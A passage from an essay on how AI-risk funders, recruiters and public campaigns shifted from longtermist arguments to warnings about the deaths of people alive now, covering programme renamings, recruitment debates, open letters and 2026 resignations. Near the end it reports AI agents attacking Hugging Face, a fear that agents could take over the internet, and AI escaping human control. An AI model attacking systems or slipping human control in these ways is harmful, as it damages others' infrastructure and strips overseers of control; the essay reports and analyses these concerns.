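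The list of programmes shows this too. Open Philanthropy's programmes under the heading "Global catastrophic risks" were biosecurity, AI, forecasting and capacity building, although the term would naturally also cover nuclear war and extreme climate change. Longtermists had already drawn up this list, though a grantmaker who started from the lives of present people and considered every danger to billions of them might have chosen the same one, since the other dangers already attract more money.

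### Public relations or a broader coalition

Barnes, a longtermist, noticed in 2023 that one organisation after another was moving away from the word. He guessed that they were doing so almost entirely for public relations. He expected the new wording to bring more money and people into work on catastrophes, which he welcomed, but he thought it might leave less for projects such as institutional reform or saving money to spend in later centuries.

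Like Lifland, he thought organisations should be open about their real reasons. He also found it disorienting that effective altruists had heavily promoted longtermism when MacAskill's book came out, then all but disowned the word little more than a year later. Hardly anyone had acknowledged or explained the change.

Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied on behalf of his organisation. He finds longtermism very compelling and was disappointed too by the general move away from it. But he wrote that the organisation's decision to replace "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks" "really was not based on PR". It wanted a heading that would suit donors with different values, including those who give to protect future generations and those who think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely enough to justify the work. It would still recommend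 projects that make sense only to a longtermist. He also said that Giving What We Can had stopped handling the Longtermism Fund's communications so that it could evaluate Longview's grants more independently, not because of the fund's image.

The denial is credible, partly because Townsend disliked the trend he was explaining. But choosing a heading to suit several kinds of donor also involves thinking about how people will react to it, which is much of public relations. It matters more whether the name hides anything, and Giving What We Can stated both motives openly. Townsend doesn't explain why Longview chose the name "Emerging Challenges Fund", which is vague enough to describe almost any charity.

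An AI safety researcher who posts as Vanessa objected to Barnes's phrase "PR concerns" for a different reason. She wrote that it implies that everyone who does the work is a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophe is for outsiders. She worked on technical AI safety and wasn't a longtermist, so she thought the new name described the people in the field more accurately.

The timing also suggests that bad publicity doesn't fully explain the change in pitch. In July 2022, Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's recruitment grants, circulated an argument for changing the pitch. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, started a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that October, a month before FTX collapsed. Torres and other critics were already attacking longtermism by then, but it had not yet become an embarrassment to its supporters.

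One forum user, Arepo, thought the older pitch was the dishonest one, and found Nanda's and Alexander's message very misleading when it came from people who took seriously only disasters that kill everyone or almost everyone. On this view, a funder becomes more honest by talking about global catastrophes if it also starts to care about those that kill 90% of people.

Stephen Clare suggested a different replacement, "caring for future generations". It would keep the distinction between disasters humanity can recover from and those it can't. He also found it had warm associations and links to environmentalism and indigenous traditions. The European surveys described earlier suggest the phrase would be popular, but none of the funders in the table adopted it.

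### From catastrophe to AI

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" program "Navigating Transformative AI", and this time it openly gave its image as a reason. Because its AI grants were mainly meant to reduce risks, some people had concluded that it opposed AI development, or technological progress in general, and it wanted to correct that impression. It also wanted a name that described what it supported rather than what it opposed.

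The change in pitch partly reflected Open Philanthropy's new interest in projects that would help people obtain AI's largest benefits, which it called a nascent area of research. This interest is closer to MacAskill's concern with better futures than to the fear of dying. The vast majority of the work Open Philanthropy funded was still meant to prevent catastrophes, and it said it had not changed how it chose grants.

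The whole organisation became Coefficient Giving a month later, for reasons unrelated to longtermism. It had worked mainly for one couple, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and now wanted to attract other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that outsiders had also often confused it with other organisations, with some journalists thinking it was part of OpenAI and some grant seekers thinking it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The organisation said that its relationship with effective altruism had not changed.

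Coefficient Giving's decision to turn its programmes into separate funds that other donors can join may matter more than its change of name. It accepts that the money may be divided between causes differently than it would have chosen. A donor who is frightened of AI can now give to the AI fund without taking a view on how AI compares with malaria or the far future.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had decided to step back. Donors had trusted those people to spend the money as intended, so the managers thought it right to close the fund instead of handing it over. Here too, the "long-term" label wasn't the stated reason. In August 2026, EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thought the field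 had too few organisations to absorb it.

Donors to the old fund had to care about the long-term course of civilisation, but the new fund's appeal depends mainly on whether they believe a forecast about AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says that the transition to advanced AI could be among the most important events in history and may not go well, but it doesn't mention future generations. The fund is probably a poor fit for people who doubt that AI will transform the world or that it poses significant risks.

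In this case the scope changed along with the wording. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for work on pandemics, while its replacement supports work on biology and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. The new fund will also consider projects on "flourishing futures" and on AI systems that might be sentient, though it expects these to be a minority of its grants. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the replacement as a new fund that needs its own evaluation. It also reports that Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, so neither fund that had the long term in its name in 2022 will continue under any name.

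### Zabel's memo

Recruiters faced a harder choice than funders, because a recruit may spend a whole career on one cause, while a donor can change causes quickly. Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy paid for many of the courses, student groups and events that introduced people to existential risk. The programme that became Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* had made more than 1,270 grants, worth over $440 million, before Coefficient Giving divided its work between two funds in November 2025. Zabel wrote her memo in July 2022 for people attending a retreat, and published it as a personal view on 2 June 2023. By then she was more confident in most of its conclusions.

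Most of the people Zabel (2023) had in mind in *EA and Longtermism* had become effective altruists first. They wanted to help others as much as possible, then came to believe that the far future mattered enormously, and only then began to work on AI or pandemics. They went on to recruit others by the same route. Zabel asked them to imagine waking up without their memories and hearing for the first time that an existential catastrophe might be close. She doubted that they would decide to teach everyone effective altruism and longtermism before asking for help. She thought they would try to convince people that the danger was large and imminent.

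She worried that the longer route was losing talented people who seem to agree with effective altruism but then do something else that excites them more, perhaps because the ideas seem too utilitarian or don't suit their tastes. She was less concerned here with those who reject it outright. The word "longtermism" also made people think of sustainability and distant problems, which was misleading if the worry was a technology that might arrive soon.

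In her alternative, recruiters would say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people are doing reckless things with technology, and that trying to stop this is good and noble. Unlike many extinction warnings, this pitch blames somebody. The blame might be the most effective part of the message, since Social Change Lab later found that only anger predicted action.

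Zabel thought such a pitch would have been worth trying ten years earlier, but that the case for it had since become much stronger. AI had visibly improved, and more people with good credentials were warning about it. COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly. When she published the memo, she added that progress in AI now seemed more important to her than the other changes.

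Her other reasons were that some effective altruists who worked on poverty or animal welfare felt AI was taking over their conferences and damaging their reputations, and that newcomers who had joined to help the poor were disappointed by what they found. She also felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while fairly confidently expecting them to end up in one part of it. This is an argument from honesty for bringing up AI sooner, whereas Lifland had used honesty to argue for mentioning future generations. The two arguments are compatible, since a recruiter can open with AI and still explain why they care about it.

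She proposed new courses, books, events and groups centred on existential risk, and a "medium-sized reallocation" of effort towards them for a few years. She wanted the effective altruist route to stay open and strong. She was unsure about building a rival to the Effective Altruism Forum, because a forum is most useful when everyone uses the same one.

### The habit of comparing causes

Most of the replies were favourable. One commenter, OllieBase, pointed out that people who want money from a funder have an incentive not to disagree with it, so their praise is weak evidence. He then raised an objection himself. If effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and just told people that the best charities were extremely good value, they might have recruited plenty of donors, but they would probably have taken much longer to notice AI. He expected their priorities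 to change again.

Jelle Donders thought that people looking for the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it is the most important, while people recruited specifically to work on existential risk have no particular habit of checking whether it still is. Donders feared that a movement of such recruits would compare causes less and become more dogmatic. Nick Laing doubted that fear would keep people involved. He thought that lasting movements, such as the civil rights movement and the major religions, have a worked-out philosophy behind them, whereas people who hear that everyone might die will agree and then go back to their lives. He suggested that somebody test this by starting a group without drawing on effective altruists.

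Zabel had anticipated part of this. She thought transformative technology would probably keep seeming close enough to justify a strong focus on existential risk. But she could imagine the welfare of digital minds becoming more important than preventing AI from escaping control, and the two aims coming into conflict. Effective altruists would then find people who had joined only to prevent a catastrophe less useful than people who shared their underlying values. She didn't think this risk outweighed the benefits of recruiting more widely.

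Donders's objection matters most for people who decide what a field works on, such as grantmakers and the heads of research groups. It matters much less for an engineer who joins a project to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because someone else has already compared the causes. A field could recruit engineers by pointing to the danger and still want some of its leaders to have the older habit of comparing causes. The objection remains untested, as does MacAskill's prediction about recruits who drift away.

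Several readers thought Zabel hadn't gone far enough. David Nash wrote that more people, especially senior professionals, are interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a category. Jaime Sevilla wanted to drop "existential risk" too, and rely on global catastrophes and the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley had proposed. Vanessa was willing to recruit talented people who didn't care about AI risk at all, as long as they had some reason to do the work, such as "it's math and it's interesting".

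### How people entered the field

Zabel's strongest counterargument to her own memo was that she knew of relatively few people working full time on existential risks from AI or biology who had entered the field through the existential risk pitch alone. When she published the memo, she added that this had seemed truer in 2022 than in 2023. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come through effective altruism, and many others through the rationalist community, which had discussed AI for years.

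This evidence is hard to interpret because recruiters had put most of their effort into effective altruism. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people in the field came in that way and 10 came in through talk of existential risk. If the first route received 95% of the effort and the second received 5%, then for each percentage point of effort the first produced

90 / 95 ≈ 0.95 people,

and the second produced

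10 / 5 = 2 people.

The pitch that had brought in far fewer people would then have been twice as productive. These numbers are invented, and they favour Zabel's proposal more than her own impression did. She wrote that the share from effective altruism was larger than she would have expected, even allowing for the emphasis on it. That suggests the older route worked well, at least for the kind of person it reached.

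For most of its history, 80,000 Hours advised people on careers across a range of problems, which it ranked partly by their effect on future generations. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, because it thought AGI might arrive within a few years. This was closer to Nash's advice than to Zabel's, since Zabel had wanted to keep a broad label for introducing people to the basic ideas. The move changed which jobs 80,000 Hours steered people into, as well as its pitch.

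Surveys of how AI safety workers entered the field can't show which reason recruits people better. They can count how many first heard of the subject from 80,000 Hours, a university group, a blog or a friend, but each of these sources may have presented both reasons. An effective altruism student group could have opened its first meeting with Nanda's argument, and a course on AI safety could have assigned a chapter by MacAskill. The surveys also leave out everyone who heard a pitch and did something else, the group Zabel was most worried about.

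Changes over time are no easier to attribute to the pitch. Recruiters changed their wording, but over the same period someone who started work on AI safety in 2024 had probably also used ChatGPT, read about the risk of extinction from AI in a newspaper and noticed that the field had more jobs. If that person says the risk to their own family persuaded them, that is good evidence about their motive, but they might have joined just as readily if recruiters had emphasized the distant future.

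## How the two reasons fared in the press and in public campaigns

Few people outside effective altruism noticed when a funder renamed a programme. The public learned of the two reasons for working on AI risk from a heavily promoted book, open letters and, by 2026, posts and essays by people who build AI.

### A successful launch

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022. Alexander joked in his *Book Review* that if the point of publishing a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Alexander listed coverage in The New Yorker, The New York Times, The Atlantic and the BBC, among others, and interviews with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Tyler Cowen. Elon Musk also tweeted about the book.

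In his reply under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill said most of the media reception had been "pretty positive so far". He based this mainly on early reviews, especially in the book trade, and on interviews and profiles, though he called The New Yorker's profile mixed. He thought the favourable articles far outweighed the criticism, which mostly concerned Musk's endorsement, effective altruism's links to billionaires and the usual objections to utilitarianism. He had seen less criticism of longtermism itself.

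He was right about the amount of coverage, but trade reviews and author interviews come early and tend to be friendly. Several reviewers had trouble with longtermism. Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, thought the book's starting point, that future people count and that we can improve their lives, might seem boringly obvious, but that its implications were not, because they would make wars, the pandemic and the cost of living crisis mere details of history. PopMatters' *Could Longtermism Cause Short-Term Damage?* found the basic idea hard to dispute but called the book blind to what we need now. The philosopher Krister Bykvist was politer in an academic review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, calling the premises "innocent-looking" and the implications "supposedly far-reaching".

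Other coverage was more favorable. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) invited readers to imagine living every human life in turn. A handful of reviews can't establish what most journalists thought, but the complaint about present needs, which Alexander had predicted in April, was about longtermism.

### The collapse of FTX

Three months later FTX went bankrupt, and a jury eventually convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. In the December after the bankruptcy, Steele wrote that longtermism had gone from philosophical discussions to headlines within the year, first because of the book and then because of the collapse. She linked to articles in the Guardian and The New York Times about Bankman-Fried and his connection to these ideas.

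Critics of longtermism now had a larger audience. On 22 November, Torres (2022) attacked the book in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*. A commenter who had helped to prepare the book disputed a claim about which experts its researchers had consulted.

Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence about whether future generations matter, and Steele spent the rest of her article on the philosophy after mentioning the collapse. But longtermists ask people to trust their judgment about remote consequences, and they had badly misjudged one of their largest donors. The scandal probably hurt longtermism most among journalists, officials and potential recruits, because most of the public had never heard of it.

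MacAskill's judgment was therefore out of date by Christmas, although it had been reasonable in August. ChatGPT had also come out by then, so the next public campaign about AI reached people who could try a capable system themselves.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gave its reasons as four questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation.

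Propaganda and unemployment would harm people alive now, while replacement or loss of control could happen within their lifetimes or long afterwards. The main text doesn't mention extinction or future generations, although its notes cite Bostrom and Carlsmith. It closes by appealing mostly to the interests of people alive now, with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have and society gets time to adapt.

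By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Some prominent signers, such as Tallinn, Häggström and Soares, had worried about existential risk for years. Others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, were not known for longtermism. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had advised the institute's staff on the draft. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some signers didn't agree with everything in the letter and that pranksters had added false names.

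The best-known objection came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on the dangers of language models the institute had cited in support. Their reply, quoted in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, described the risks raised in the letter as the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that harms from AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

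In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had noted longtermists among the campaign's organisers and backers.

Alexander had expected this kind of wording to forestall the charge of neglecting present suffering, but critics still made that charge against the institute because of who had organised and paid for the campaign. The institute answered that it also cared about discrimination and misinformation, and that nobody had to choose between the problems.

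### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it had more than 350 signatures. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

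The sentence doesn't explain why extinction would be bad, so longtermists can read it as a warning about the loss of the future and everyone else as a warning about their own deaths. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war supports the second reading, and the experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that most readers will have thought of the victims. Torres nevertheless saw longtermism behind it, while most Americans polled agreed with it.

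Altman and Hassabis ran companies that the pause letter had asked to stop training their largest models. The new statement was easier for them to sign because it called for no specific action. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the warning as the worry of a few philosophers, but also allowed critics to call it advertising.

### A campaign about everyone's death

By 2025 the near-term reason appeared in the title of a book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out its wider case in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expected "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it arrived this decade, and quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement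 to support their case.

The campaign group ControlAI also wants a ban. Its *Superintelligent AI* opens by claiming that top experts consider the risk of extinction comparable to nuclear war, then asks visitors to take action. Its list of press coverage includes a December 2025 Guardian report that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician can support such regulation without holding any view about people in the distant future.

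Even without the moral philosophy, the warning didn't sound sensible to everyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thought they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence to justify them. MacAskill had heard similar complaints in 2022.

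### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen in the next few years.

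All three were talking about people now alive. If Hubinger's lower bound is right, the expected number of deaths is

8 billion × 10% ÷ 10 years = 80 million a year,

more than the roughly 62 million people who currently die each year from all causes. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and in the post he gave no calculation to support it. Still, someone who believes it hardly needs future generations as a reason to act.

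Within two days, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with earlier resignations and concluded that the argument had not obviously changed. The table shows the two he compared by views on X.

| Date | Who resigned | Phrase from the announcement | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
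| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 150 million |

The quoted phrases from Leike's and Coxon's posts are quite different, although Lichtenberg called the posts nearly identical. Leike complained about a company's priorities and Sharma's warning was vague, whereas Coxon told readers that they might die and roughly when. This blunter reason may have helped Coxon's post draw a political reaction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky had written in Time three years earlier that literally everyone on Earth would die, and no comparable reaction followed.

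This time politicians from both American parties responded. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Critics again suspected hype. Coxon replied in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon had alarmed the public without telling them what to do. ControlAI, by contrast, gives frightened people a demand to make.

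### Slowing down and staying in control

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. It begins with the people AI could save. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI improved.

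Amodei weighed dangers in the next few years against cures in the next few years, much as Bostrom had done when he considered only existing people. The short delay Amodei had in mind also fits a focus on existing people. He believed that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, whereas Bostrom's model often recommends decades of delay when all future generations count. But Amodei also had practical reasons for keeping the delay short, especially the fear that authoritarian governments would build AI first, so its length is weak evidence about whose lives he counts.

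Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In 2022 Karpf had dismissed AGI as nowhere close. His objection now was about who should have power over the technology, and it would apply equally to a company that talked about future generations.

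Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thought stopping was infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei proposed legislation including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed parts of the proposal but was frustrated that Amodei opened with AI's great potential and asserted without argument that careful work could make the risks very small.

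Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It bases the case for limits on individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future, which doesn't fit neatly under either reason. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen them only when safety methods and human abilities improve. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

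They also argued that something vastly beyond our understanding might be beyond our control even if perfectly aligned. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this line. People could lose control in this way without anyone dying. The loss would matter to people alive now because they would have less say over their own lives, and to longtermists because it might be permanent. But someone who counted only the extra years living people stood to gain would rarely promise never to build superintelligence. On Bostrom's figures, such a person would prefer even very dangerous AI to none.

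Altman warned of extinction in 2015 and 2023 but now talks mainly about who will be in charge. The public argument has therefore not simply shifted from concern for distant generations to concern about the deaths of living people.

### What the new reason can explain

The near-term reason probably made it easier for very different people to take part. Cruz and Sanders can both want to prevent everyone from dying without agreeing about population ethics or much else. It seems unlikely that either would make a public argument based on 10¹⁶ future people who might never be born.

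It explains much less about when the public started to listen. AI became far more capable between Yudkowsky's warning and Coxon's. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This progress also changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was objecting to the timing, so a different moral reason in the letter would not have answered him.

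The messengers mattered too, though fame explains the response to the 2023 statement better than the reaction to Coxon. Hinton and the heads of the leading companies were obvious people for newspapers to quote. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but his post was hard to ignore because senior colleagues confirmed it and because, the July before, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing development.

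Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the audience. A majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. His explanation is plausible, since Social Change Lab had also linked anger to action. But his only evidence is the timing, and Sharma's warning reached about a million views just as opinion was turning.

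Luck may also have contributed. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Whether a cascade starts can depend on which accounts happen to share a post first, so another campaigner who copied Coxon's wording might get only a thousand views.

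Faster progress in AI also makes it hard to tell how much of the attention was due to the near-term argument. That progress probably led advocates to stop mentioning future generations, and it gave journalists and politicians more reason to listen whichever argument advocates used.
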